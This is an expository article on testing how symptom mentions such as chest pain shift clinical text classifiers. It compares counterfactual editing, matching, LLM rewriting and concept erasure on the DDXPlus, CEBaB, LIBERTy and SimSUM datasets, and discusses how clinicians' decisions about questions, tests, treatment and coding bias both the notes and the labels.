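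The classifier may still respond to chest pain even though the four heart diseases are missing from the TReATE table. Because they are in neither half of the table, each must have a value between 0.0056 and 0.0693. Unstable angina averages about 3% in the sample of 100 records, so a shift of 0.06 would be large for it but too small to reach the top five. A rise in probability could also be split among the heart diseases. If chest pain raised each of the four by 0.04, their combined probability would rise by 0.16, almost twice the CONEXP for bronchitis, but none would reach the top five. Adding up the signed shifts for related diseases would reveal such an effect.

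Even so, the results don't support Romanus and colleagues' conclusion that diseases with chest pain as a recognised symptom are strongly influenced by it. The most obvious examples are missing, while two of the five largest shifts are for muscle disorders.

Small values are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Croup and bronchiolitis mainly affect young children, and under-fives make up only about 6% of the census population that DDXPlus draws on. A classifier that rarely predicts these diseases will show almost no average shift for them, even if chest pain affects its predictions in the few texts where these diseases are plausible.

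### A repaired study

Romanus and colleagues chose the forgetting method because writing counterfactual texts by hand is slow. With DDXPlus, nobody has to write them by hand. Each patient is a list of coded findings, so a program can change the list and generate the dialogue again with every other sentence unchanged. A better study could proceed as follows:

1. **Label from the codes.** Define chest pain by the recorded pain locations instead of key words, decide whether the breast and the back of the chest count, and report the share of patients who have it.

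2. **Train one good classifier on the actual diseases.** The differential contains the judgements of a private rule-based system, which outsiders can't run again on an edited case. The investigator should report accuracy and check that the average prediction for each disease is close to its frequency.

3. **Edit in both directions.** Remove chest pain from patients who have it and add it to patients who don't. If the chest is the only location, removing it also means removing the pain's intensity, character and spread. Moving the pain to another part of the body is a separate edit, which measures the effect of location.

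4. **Report signed shifts for all 49 diseases**, in probability and log-odds, with totals for groups such as heart disease. Softmax is more suitable than sparsemax here because it keeps the log-odds defined.

5. **Calculate the expected shift from the training records.** Since DDXPlus draws most findings independently within a disease, age group and sex, their likelihood ratios nearly multiply. An investigator can therefore estimate how far chest pain should move each disease in a particular case, which is rarely possible with real notes.

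The expected probability shifts may be small because the other findings will often be enough to identify the disease without chest pain. In *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several illnesses at once, a simple logistic regression on DDXPlus findings named the right disease in 99.5% of 200 single-illness cases, which had a median of 15 findings each. The investigator should therefore also remove groups of related findings to check whether chest pain matters when there is less other evidence.

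The investigator could then use the forgetting method alongside the edits, with breathlessness, cough and fever as control concepts. The comparison encoder would have the same extra training without the chest pain head. Both encoders would stay frozen under the same kind of disease layer, and the investigator would repeat the training with several random seeds. Comparing signed changes separately for texts with and without chest pain, within groups that share the same control symptoms, would show the direction of the change, which the published values do not. If the results still disagreed with the edited dialogues, the edits would be more reliable, because the program that made them changed only the pain.

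## Testing the tests on cases whose causes are known

Matching, rewriting and erasure can give different estimates of a symptom's effect on a classifier, and researchers can't tell from real notes which estimate is closest to the true effect. They therefore test the methods on collections where each text has a partner that differs in one concept. The difference between the classifier's predictions for the two texts is the reference effect. A good method estimates this effect closely without using the partner.

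### Restaurant reviews with human edits

In 2022, Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB, the first large collection of this kind. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed on the label the editor had aimed for.

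For a BERT classifier that predicted one to five stars, even the best of these five methods, matching with another diner's review, had an average error of 0.62, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.87. Regression adjustment scored 0.64, null-space projection 0.71, CONEXP 0.72 and CausaLM 0.77. Each score is the average of three distances, explained below. CausaLM was at a disadvantage because it can only imitate removing a concept, while about two-fifths of the edited pairs switch between good and bad.

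Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, then had ChatGPT rewrite the reviews. This seemed to be the best method by far. When the prompt included a few examples, the average error across five classifiers was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the best new matching method and 0.58 for Abraham and colleagues' matching method.

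But the reference texts in this benchmark are themselves guesses. A worker who changes "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter" is imagining what the diner would have written, and nobody can check whether the worker is right.

### Equations for three diseases

In January 2026, Toker and colleagues replaced the human editors with a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from the variables that cause it, with random noise representing all other influences. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, has one set of texts about diseases, one about job applicants and one about violence against nurses. In the disease set, each patient has migraine, sinusitis or influenza with equal probability. The disease influences seven symptoms, each absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2).

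| Symptom | Sum before noise | Noise (mean, spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 0.9 if migraine | −0.1, 0.6 |
| Light sensitivity | 0.9 if migraine | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Facial pain | 0.8 if sinusitis | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Weakness | 0.7 if influenza | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Nasal congestion | 0.7 if sinusitis, 0.4 if influenza | 0, 0.7 |
| Fever | 0.4 if sinusitis, 0.6 if influenza | 0, 0.6 |
| Headache | 0.7 if migraine, 0.4 if sinusitis, plus 0.3 × light sensitivity and 0.3 × congestion | −0.1, 0.5 |

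The program adds the noise, rounds the result to a whole number and limits it to the range from 0 to 2.

These equations determine how strongly each symptom should count as evidence. The following calculation for dizziness is original, not a result that Toker and colleagues report, and it reads the second noise figure as a standard deviation. In a migraine patient, the sum averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Dizziness is present if the sum reaches 0.5, which is half a standard deviation below that average, so 69% of migraine patients are dizzy. In the other two diseases the average is −0.1, and 0.5 is a full standard deviation above it, so only 16% are dizzy. Bayes' theorem then gives

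P(migraine | dizziness) = 0.691 / (0.691 + 0.159 + 0.159) = 0.685

Dizziness should therefore raise the probability of migraine from 33% to about 69%, if nothing else is known about the patient, and its absence should lower it to 15%. Mild dizziness alone gives a probability of 65%, and strong dizziness 94%. Toker and colleagues' description of the noise mentions a variance. If the second figure is a variance, the frequencies become 65% and 22%, and dizziness raises the probability of migraine only to 60%.

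Here, dizziness is independent of everything else once the disease is fixed, so changing it from absent to present should multiply the odds of migraine by about 12 in every case. For real patients, though, a symptom's likelihood ratio usually depends on which other symptoms they have.

### How one change spreads to another symptom

To make a counterfactual text, Toker and colleagues keep the patient's disease and noise values, set one symptom to a new level and recalculate whatever depends on it. The only symptoms that influence another are light sensitivity and congestion, which both affect headache.

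Suppose a migraine patient has strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a headache noise value of −0.3. The headache sum is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.0, a mild headache. Without the light sensitivity, the sum would be 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the headache would disappear too. If the noise value were 0, the sum would fall from 1.3 to 0.7 and the headache would stay mild. Under the published equations, removing strong light sensitivity changes the headache level in about 58% of migraine patients without congestion. The reference effect of light sensitivity is therefore a total effect, which includes its effect through headache.

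GPT-4o then writes a forum post from the list of symptoms, a persona and a template. The persona supplies a job, a hobby and a family story, and the template is a narrative outline taken from a real Reddit post. Both versions of a case use the same persona and template. Toker and colleagues also set GPT-4o to choose its most probable wording every time, so that random word choices don't add differences between the two versions. This produces 932 pairs of disease texts for testing.

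The two versions still differ in more than the symptom. In a published example, the new version is meant to remove a psychiatric technician's mild weakness. It correctly drops the sentence about being more tired than usual, but adds that she struggles to keep up with the energy of her niece and nephew, which a classifier could easily interpret as weakness.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

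Toker and colleagues use two measures to compare a method's estimate with the reference effect. The error distance is the average of three quantities, which Abraham and colleagues had reported separately:

- the straight-line distance between the two sets of changes;
- the cosine distance, which depends only on direction and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite one;
- the difference in overall size, ignoring direction.

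Suppose that removing a symptom changes a classifier's probabilities for migraine, sinusitis and influenza by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, and a method estimates the changes as −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of changes is 0.14, the cosine distance is 0.02 and the difference in length is 0.13, so the error, which is their average, is 0.10. An estimate that matched the true changes but with every sign reversed would have an error of 0.92. An estimate of no change would have an error of 0.58, if its undefined cosine distance is counted as 1.

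Gat and colleagues proposed order-faithfulness, a criterion that a method meets if it ranks effects correctly. Toker and colleagues turned it into a score. They take two changes to the same text, such as removing dizziness and removing fever, and check for each disease whether the method identifies which change raises the disease's probability more. The score is the share of correct answers, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. If removing dizziness changes the probability of migraine by −0.3 and removing fever changes it by +0.1, a method that estimates −0.05 and +0.02 gets the order right, even though it badly underestimates the size of both effects. The measure therefore suits methods whose scores have no fixed scale.

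### Scores on the disease texts

Toker and colleagues applied the methods to five classifiers. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 of the disease texts, and asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o for a diagnosis without training them. LEACE needs access to a model's internals, and they ran it only on the three trained models. The last two columns show averages of the published results for those three models, which makes the comparison fairer.

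| Method | Error, all five | Order, all five | Error, trained three | Order, trained three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on a fine-tuned model | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Matching on predicted symptom probabilities | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Matching on exact predicted symptom levels | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
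| LEACE | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The best-performing method trains a DeBERTa model to diagnose the texts. For each case, it then finds the three texts that have the desired level of the symptom and are closest to the original in that model's internal representation. Its error was lowest for the DeBERTa classifier, at 0.18, probably because the matching model and the classifier had the same design and task. For GPT-4o its error was 0.46, barely better than the 0.47 for matching on symptom probabilities. An investigator testing a commercial model may therefore gain little from the extra training.

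The methods also differ in how well they rank whole symptoms by importance. For GPT-4o, matching on a fine-tuned model correctly ordered 20 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven symptoms, while rewriting correctly ordered 12.

When compared on the same three models, rewriting has lower error than LEACE and their order scores are almost equal, although the published averages slightly favor LEACE in both error (0.65 against 0.67) and order (0.46 against 0.36). The test may also have been unfair to LEACE, because an erasure formula fitted to one layer may not remove the symptom from another. According to the description of the experiment, Toker and colleagues calculated the formula from each model's final layer but applied it at the embedding layer, where the model first turns words into numbers.

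### Why rewriting did well on reviews and badly here

Toker and colleagues think the restaurant benchmark made rewriting look better than it is. Its human editors changed only a few words, as language models do, so a model could score well by editing like a person. In LIBERTy, the reference text follows from the equations. The rewriting model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, doesn't have access to them, so it lacks the information needed to determine what else should change. When it removes light sensitivity, for example, it can't determine whether this patient's headache should fade too. Matching uses texts that were already generated from the equations.

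This also limits Gat and colleagues' theorem that counterfactual estimates always rank average effects correctly. The proof requires the substitute text to get the same prediction, on average, as the true counterfactual, and a fluent rewrite may not.

Changes that spread to other symptoms are a difficulty, but they can't explain most of the poor result on the disease texts. For five of the seven symptoms, the correct counterfactual leaves every other symptom unchanged, as a careful edit would. The job applicant texts have many more dependencies, with education influencing socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates. If spreading changes were the main problem, rewriting should have done worse on these texts, but it did better, with an error of 0.52 and an order score of 0.52.

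Clearer instructions didn't help much either. Toker and colleagues tested four prompts on the applicant texts, each giving Gemini different information about which concepts to hold fixed and which could change. The errors ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59. They call the prompt that named the dependent concepts the best and used it everywhere else, although another prompt did slightly better on both measures. Stricter checking could make estimates of total effects worse. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues reject rewrites that alter too many other concepts. If their check allowed no such changes, it would reject a correct rewrite in which the headache fades along with the light sensitivity.

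Part of matching's lead may also come from wording. GPT-4o writes the reference text afresh, while Gemini keeps most of the original sentences. Suppose a phrase in the original raises the prediction for migraine by 0.1. GPT-4o's new text will often lack that phrase, and the reference effect then includes a fall of about 0.1 unrelated to the symptom. Matched texts usually lack the phrase too, so the matching estimate also includes this fall. A minimal edit keeps the phrase, so its estimate leaves the fall out. Toker and colleagues could measure the effect of wording by having GPT-4o write each case twice, with the same symptoms but different templates, and comparing the predictions.

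The results for individual classifiers raise another doubt. Guessing should give an order score of about 0.5, and rewriting scored 0.46 to 0.48 for the three trained models, but 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Llama-3.1. The Llama-3.1 estimates seem to point mostly in the wrong direction, which could be a mistake in the calculation rather than a failure of rewriting. A score of 0.10 could also arise if most rewrites left the prediction unchanged, because a tie can't match the sign of a real difference. But judging by how strongly Llama-3.1 reacts to the symptoms, estimates of no change would have an error of at most about 0.55, and the reported error is 0.78. Estimates of the right size with every sign reversed would have an error of about 0.87. Anyone relying on the overall scores of 0.67 and 0.36 should first rerun this part from the published code.

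The safest reading is that rewriting was unreliable for the three trained models and that its results for the other two need checking. The ranking of matching methods isn't stable either. In the restaurant benchmark, Gat and colleagues matched reviews using a model they had fine-tuned to predict the star rating, an approach much like the best method here. The error was 0.66, the same as for picking a review at random.

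### Sensitivity to each symptom

The paired texts also show how strongly each classifier reacts to a symptom, which Toker and colleagues report as the average absolute sum over all changes in the symptom's level. The table lists their figures for two classifiers beside the share of patients with each symptom, calculated from the equations as for dizziness.

| Symptom | Migraine | Sinusitis | Influenza | DeBERTa's reaction | GPT-4o's reaction |
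|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sensitivity | 88% | 27% | 27% | 0.693 | 0.879 |
| Facial pain | 31% | 80% | 31% | 0.593 | 0.644 |
| Dizziness | 69% | 16% | 16% | 0.505 | 0.364 |
| Weakness | 31% | 31% | 75% | 0.415 | 0.215 |
| Headache | 82% | 57% | 25% | 0.398 | 0.369 |
| Nasal congestion | 24% | 61% | 44% | 0.395 | 0.684 |
| Fever | 20% | 43% | 57% | 0.243 | 0.504 |

DeBERTa was trained on these texts, and its responses roughly follow the frequencies. It responds most to symptoms that clearly separate one disease from the other two, and least to fever, which should raise the probability of influenza only from 33% to 47%.

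GPT-4o was not trained on these cases, so it relied on what it had learned elsewhere. It reacts twice as strongly as DeBERTa to fever and half as strongly to weakness. In the equations, a fifth of migraine patients have a fever, which would surprise most doctors. A classifier with sound medical knowledge could therefore react to fever more strongly than these data justify.

For the job applicants, Toker and colleagues can also report true effects. Education influences an applicant's quality in the equations, so they simulate a change in education and measure how much quality changes. The true effect is 1.357, compared with 1.297 for DeBERTa's predictions and 0.679 for GPT-4o's.

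The disease table has no such row because the disease causes the symptoms, so the true effect of every symptom on the disease is zero. Zero would be the wrong target for a classifier that has to treat symptoms as evidence.

A suitable target is the shift that the equations give for an ideal classifier applying Bayes' theorem. For dizziness, that is the twelvefold increase in the odds of migraine. Checking DeBERTa against this target would require the signed change for each disease instead of the sum of absolute changes.

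### Three diseases and synthetic posts

The classifier in this test must divide all its probability among migraine, sinusitis and influenza. If it lowers the probability of migraine, it has to raise that of sinusitis or influenza, whereas a doctor who hears about a sudden severe headache might suspect bleeding around the brain. The three diseases are also equally common in the test, which no clinic would see all year round.

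The posts omit absent symptoms rather than saying the patient doesn't have them. In the published example, the patient's symptom list becomes one item shorter. Changing a symptom to "absent" therefore tests the effect of deleting its mention, and the benchmark can't show whether a classifier misreads "no dizziness".

Five annotators checked a sample of the disease posts and found that the text expressed or implied every symptom level. They rated the pairs 4.62 out of 5 for how plausibly one person could have written both. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o followed its instructions, but not that patients write this way. GPT-4o is also one of the classifiers under test, and it may interpret its own prose more easily than a hurried message from a patient.

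Toker and colleagues argue that the equations don't need to match medicine, because a method only has to recover how the classifier behaves, whether or not that behaviour is medically sound. That is true, but the ranking of the methods changed completely between restaurant reviews and these posts, so it could change again for hospital notes.

The language models, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also out of date, and a newer one might write much better counterfactuals. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests more recent systems, including GPT-5, partly on cases from two expert-built models of fever and crying in children. It asks the systems for the probability of a condition given a set of findings and compares their stated beliefs with their decisions, so it doesn't test how the wording of a patient's account affects a diagnosis.

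A collection closer to the chest pain problem already exists. Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester (2024), in *SimSUM*, generated 10,000 records of visits to a family doctor from a network of probabilities that a medical expert had specified. GPT-4o then wrote a note for each visit without naming the diagnosis. The diseases are pneumonia and the common cold, and one of the five symptoms is pain in the chest or airways. The probability of pain follows the noisy OR formula, with a chance of 30% for pneumonia, 20% for a cough, 15% for chronic lung disease, 10% for a cold and 5% for anything else. A patient with pneumonia and a cough, but no cold or chronic lung disease, has pain with probability

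1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.47

Without the cough, the probability would be 0.34. An investigator could therefore test whether a method separates the effect of a cough from the effect of the pain it causes. The expert also specified how often a note should mention each symptom. A note should mention pain 75% of the time when the patient has it and 30% when the patient doesn't, so some notes deny symptoms and others omit them.

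SimSUM doesn't include counterfactual pairs, and making them would take some care. Rabaey and colleagues generated the notes using GPT-4o with a good deal of randomness, so a second note for the same patient could differ in many ways. The description of a patient's pain also depends on its cause. Pain from pneumonia may be on one side or linked to breathing, while pain from a cold may burn in the windpipe. Deleting the pain from a note would therefore also delete a clue to the disease, and adding pain would mean choosing which clue to include.

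## How clinical decisions shape the text, the labels and the right answer

The notes in SimSUM follow a fixed rule for how often a doctor writes down each symptom. In a real clinic, doctors decide which symptoms to write down for each patient, usually after they have begun to suspect a diagnosis. They also choose the tests and treatment, and someone later chooses the codes that serve as training labels. A classifier trained on such records learns from all these choices, so its response to a mention of chest pain may partly reflect what a doctor thought about the pain.

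### From complaint to training label

A hypothetical 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a tight feeling in his chest. The table shows how his case becomes part of a training set.

| Stage | Decision | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | A nurse shortens his account to a few words | "Like a belt around me" becomes "chest pain" |
| Questions | A doctor suspects the heart and asks about arm pain, sweating and exertion | The note answers those questions and says nothing about heartburn |
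| Tests | The doctor orders an electrocardiogram and a blood test | The orders reveal the suspicion, whatever the results |
| Treatment | The doctor gives nitroglycerin | The drug appears in the note, and the pain may be gone at the next examination |
| Summary | A doctor completes the record at discharge | The final diagnosis can colour the account of the arrival |
| Coding | Hospital staff choose diagnosis codes | The codes become the labels |

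A doctor who suspected a stomach problem would have asked about meals and acid, so the classifier would have received a different text about the same man.

Hindsight is a particular risk in the MIMIC-III hospital notes. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, made 48,745 admission notes from the database's discharge summaries by keeping only the sections whose contents staff would know at arrival, such as the complaint, the medical history and the physical examination. Some of these sections still recorded that the patient had died, so the researchers had to filter out such phrases before they could predict deaths. Phrases like "patient deceased" are much easier to find than a description of chest pain that is fuller because the pain turned out to be a heart attack.

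### Questions, answers and silence

Suppose that pain in the left arm is equally common, at 30%, in patients with and without heart disease, so it has no diagnostic value at all. Doctors ask about it in 90% of the patients who have heart disease, because something else about them looked suspicious, and in 20% of the others. They write down every answer. If 10% of all patients have heart disease, the notes look like this:

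| Arm pain in the note | Patients with heart disease | Patients without | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 27% | 6% | 33% |
| Denied | 63% | 14% | 33% |
| Not mentioned | 10% | 80% | 1.4% |

A classifier that learned these frequencies perfectly would give heart disease a probability of 33% whether the patient had arm pain or denied it. If an investigator deleted the mention of arm pain, the probability would fall to 1.4%, and the investigator might conclude that the classifier treats arm pain as powerful evidence. Changing the mention to a denial would leave the probability at 33%, showing that the symptom itself has no effect here. The fall after deletion comes from removing the evidence that the clinician asked about arm pain.

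In real notes, patients volunteer some symptoms, and busy doctors probably leave out more denials than positive answers. If doctors omit denials mainly when they consider the disease unlikely, a recorded denial suggests they had some suspicion of it, and comparing a denial with a positive answer no longer isolates the effect of the symptom.

In the table, a classifier that gives the disease a higher probability after a denial than after silence correctly matches the training notes. This complicates the section on editing, which treated that pattern as a serious fault. The pattern would still do harm in an intake program that asks every patient about arm pain, because there the question doesn't indicate that anyone suspected the disease.

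Clinicians also express judgements through their choice of words. Feder and colleagues reproduce an invented nursing note about a depressed patient who "convincingly denies suicidal ideas". The word "convincingly" is the nurse's judgement of the patient's denial. An investigator testing the effect of the denial would have to decide whether to treat that word as part of it.

The same note illustrates how hard it is to change writing style. Feder and colleagues highlight its words by length, which other researchers have used as a rough measure of style. Long words occur throughout, so replacing them with shorter ones would mean rewriting much of the note and could change its clinical content. Word length also varies by section, since a list of vital signs has short words whoever writes it. A classifier that has linked a wordy style to depression, as in the earlier example, may fail on a brief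 note with the same clinical information. Feder and colleagues had no clinical notes to test this on, so the example is only an illustration. An investigator who knows who wrote each note can check for the problem by leaving all notes by some clinicians out of the training data, then comparing the measured shifts on those notes with the shifts on the rest.

### Diagnoses already named in the note

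An admission note can contain diagnoses from the patient's medical history, and emergency staff may have added another before the note was written. Van Aken and colleagues found that admission notes mention most of the diseases that the hospital later codes. They then asked how much their model was just copying these names. The model, a variant of BERT with extra training on patient notes and medical articles, predicts 1,266 groups of diagnosis codes.

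| Diagnoses | Macro-averaged AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 83.54 |
| Mentioned in the admission text | 87.10 |
| Not mentioned | 82.35 |

AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. "Macro-averaged" means every diagnosis counts equally, however rare. The model ranks patients well even for diagnoses that the text doesn't name, so it does more than copy diagnoses from the text.

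The 82.35 may still not come from reasoning about symptoms. Mentions of diagnoses were labelled automatically, which could have missed some, and a note can reveal a disease without naming it, for instance by listing insulin among the patient's drugs. The two groups also contain different diseases. Chronic conditions such as diabetes make up much of the first group and could be easier to predict for other reasons, so the gap of 4.75 points is only a rough measure of how much the names help.

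Diagnoses named in a note mostly hide the effects that a symptom test tries to measure. If a note lists "known coronary artery disease", deleting the mention of chest pain will probably change the classifier's output little, even if the classifier responds strongly to chest pain in other notes. Investigators should report the change in output separately for notes that name the predicted disease and notes that don't. They could also remove the disease name and the drugs that imply it, then repeat the chest pain edit.

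### Tests that predict by being ordered

Hospitals collect most blood samples early in the morning, so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample taken at another time often means that somebody was worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, reports that the time of day at which a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The review also describes how test timing misled researchers who attributed a daily cycle in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of that cycle to the more frequent testing of sicker patients.

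Sicker patients also tend to have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of a standard scale, who have severe illness, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in the healthiest class, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Keeping only patients with plenty of data therefore selects for sick ones, and keeping only long notes probably does too.

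Even a missing value can lower a predicted risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model adds up a separate score for each feature, plus scores for a few pairs of features, so the researchers could see what each one contributed. One feature was blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The model lowered the predicted risk for patients with no measurement, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had evidently entered zero for every rate they considered normal.

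These studies concern measurements, but doctors also choose which symptoms to ask about, for similar reasons. An easy test for a text classifier is to add a test order with no result to a note, such as "troponin sent, result pending" (troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle). If the predicted probability of a heart attack rises, the classifier is responding to the doctor's suspicion, since the added text contains no finding.

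### Treatment and the asthma case

In the mid-1990s, a project set out to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

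The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A program that used the pattern to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their death rate. The project's researchers could have fixed this fault in the neural networks, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, the networks might have treated pregnancy as protective.

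Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from that project, 10.86% of whom died. Their readable model found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that such patients seek care earlier and receive more aggressive treatment, but present this as a possibility to investigate further. They could correct the model by deleting a feature's score or redrawing its curve.

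Every patient in the data already had pneumonia, and the models predicted death, not a diagnosis. The case therefore doesn't show that a model learned that asthma protects against getting pneumonia, though people sometimes retell it that way. It can also show only so much about diagnostic classifiers, because treatment that starts after a disease has begun can change whether the patient survives but not which disease it was.

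The same mechanism affects a diagnostic label when treatment can prevent what the label records. Suppose the label records whether a patient has had a heart attack by discharge. Without treatment, 30% of patients who arrive with chest pain would have one, as would 15% of the rest. Doctors treat the patients with chest pain and prevent two-thirds of their heart attacks. The records then show heart attacks in 10% of patients with chest pain and 15% of patients without it, so a classifier trained on them learns that chest pain lowers the probability of a heart attack. This prediction is accurate as long as doctors keep treating chest pain the same way.

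Whether such a model is wrong depends on its purpose. In the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the original pneumonia model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under current care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment. For a diagnostic classifier, investigators should similarly state whether the label means the disease at arrival or the diagnosis after treatment, and calculate the expected shift for that label.

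### What a diagnosis code records

A code records what somebody decided to enter, so it may omit conditions the patient had. Doctors reviewed 20 randomly chosen cases for van Aken and colleagues, and in 60% the text contained signs of a diagnosis or procedure that had no code. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 36% and 81%. But the result fits earlier work cited by van Aken and colleagues, which found MIMIC-III to be under-coded by up to 35%. They also found that staff coded some routine intensive care procedures inconsistently.

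Missing codes distort the expected shift if they depend on the symptoms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have heart disease. Chest pain occurs in 60 of these and in 180 of the other 900, which gives an odds ratio of 6. Staff enter the code for 54 of the 60 heart patients with chest pain, because the diagnosis is obvious, but for only 20 of the 40 without it. The odds ratio between chest pain and the code is then

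(54 × 740) / (20 × 186) = 10.7

A classifier that learned the codes perfectly would reproduce the hospital's coding habits, so it would seem to overreact to chest pain when compared with a careful clinical study.

Scoring predictions against codes also counts some reasonable ones as errors. In 85% of the 20 reviewed cases, the model had predicted at least one uncoded diagnosis or other outcome that the doctors considered medically reasonable. Requiring only one such prediction per case is a lenient standard when the model has so many codes to choose from, but the result fits the earlier point that a record covers only one possible path of care.

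A few such errors can matter a great deal. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared an automated selection of pneumonia patients with a carefully checked set. The two were similar overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the death rate. Narrowing the selection improved the result, though the researchers warn that a much narrower group might have its own biases, which would be hard to estimate. Testing a classifier only on textbook cases of angina carries the same risk.

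### The likeliest disease or the cause of the symptoms

Even with perfect labels, people can disagree about what a diagnosis should be. Most diagnostic programs rank diseases by their probability given the findings. Some researchers argue that programs should instead look for the disease that is causing the symptoms, as a doctor does. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. The patient may well have emphysema, a lung disease common among smokers, but it is unlikely to explain these symptoms, so angina is a better diagnosis even if it is less probable.

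They set three requirements for a measure of how well a disease explains a patient's symptoms. It should be proportional to the probability that the patient has the disease, it should be zero for a disease that can't cause any of the symptoms, and it should favour diseases that explain more of them. Ranking by probability meets only the first. They propose two measures that meet all three:

- Expected disablement is the number of the patient's symptoms that would be expected to disappear if the disease were cured.
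- Expected sufficiency is the number that would be expected to remain if every other cause were removed.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that half of a group of smokers have emphysema, which in this example never causes chest pain, and 5% have angina, independently of the emphysema. Angina produces chest pain with a probability of 0.6, and other causes produce it with a probability of 0.05. Under the noisy OR rule from the section on medical knowledge, the chance of chest pain is 0.62 with angina and 0.05 without it, so

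P(pain) = 0.05 × 0.62 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0785

Curing the angina removes the pain only if the patient has angina, the angina produced the pain and nothing else did:

expected disablement = (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.95) / 0.0785 = 0.36

| Disease | Probability before | Probability with chest pain | Expected disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Angina | 5% | 39% | 0.36 |

Ranking by probability puts emphysema first, while ranking by expected disablement puts angina first. Chest pain raises the probability of angina by 34 points and leaves that of emphysema unchanged, so the shift in probability already separates the two diseases. This criticism therefore applies less to a test of shifts than to a test of the top-ranked disease.

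It isn't fully protected, though. Suppose the note doesn't reveal whether the patient smokes, half of all patients do, and only 5% of non-smokers have emphysema and 1% have angina. Chest pain then makes smoking more likely, which raises the probability of emphysema from 27.5% to about 31%. A classifier that estimates probabilities correctly should make this small shift, but one meant to identify the cause of the pain should not.

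The researchers tested their measures on 1,671 cases, each written by one doctor and checked by others. Their disease model was a network linking risk factors, diseases and symptoms, with numbers from medical experts and disease statistics. They kept this network the same and changed only the rule for ranking diseases. Forty-four doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases, listing as many diseases as they wished, and the programs gave lists of the same length.

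| | Share of lists containing the true disease |
|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 71.40% |
| Ranking by probability | 72.52% |
| Causal ranking | 77.26% |

The causal ranking would have placed in the top quarter of the doctors. It ranked the true disease higher than the probability ranking did in 24.7% of all cases and lower in 1.9%. The benefit was largest for very rare diseases, where it ranked the true disease higher in 32.9% of cases.

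Most of this gain came from further down the list, as the causal ranking was only 2.5% more accurate when each program could name just one disease. The test cases may also have helped the causal ranking, because each was meant to be a typical presentation of one disease, and the measure ranks diseases higher when they explain many symptoms. Real patients also have unrelated complaints and findings left over from old illnesses, so the advantage could be smaller in a clinic.

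A more basic objection is that the probability can mean different things. In the smoker example, it is the probability that the patient has the disease. But if a doctor labels each visit with the one disease that explains the complaint, a classifier trained on those labels already estimates the probability that a disease is the explanation. The same applies to the original DDXPlus records, where a single disease generates each patient's illness. The criticism is strongest for models like the one trained on MIMIC-III, whose labels cover everything the hospital coded for the stay.

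The causal measures can also give a score of zero to a disease that matters. Silent high blood pressure, for example, explains none of the patient's symptoms, but a doctor would want to treat it. Calculating these measures also requires a causal model of the diseases, not just a text classifier's output, and patient records can't fully confirm the model's assumptions.

### Weighing danger

Doctors often consider a heart attack first when a patient has chest pain, even if they think that a strained muscle is more likely. They are weighing the harm of missing it as well as the probability. Suppose that missing acute coronary syndrome does 40 times as much harm as an unnecessary set of tests. Testing is worthwhile when

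probability × 40 > 1

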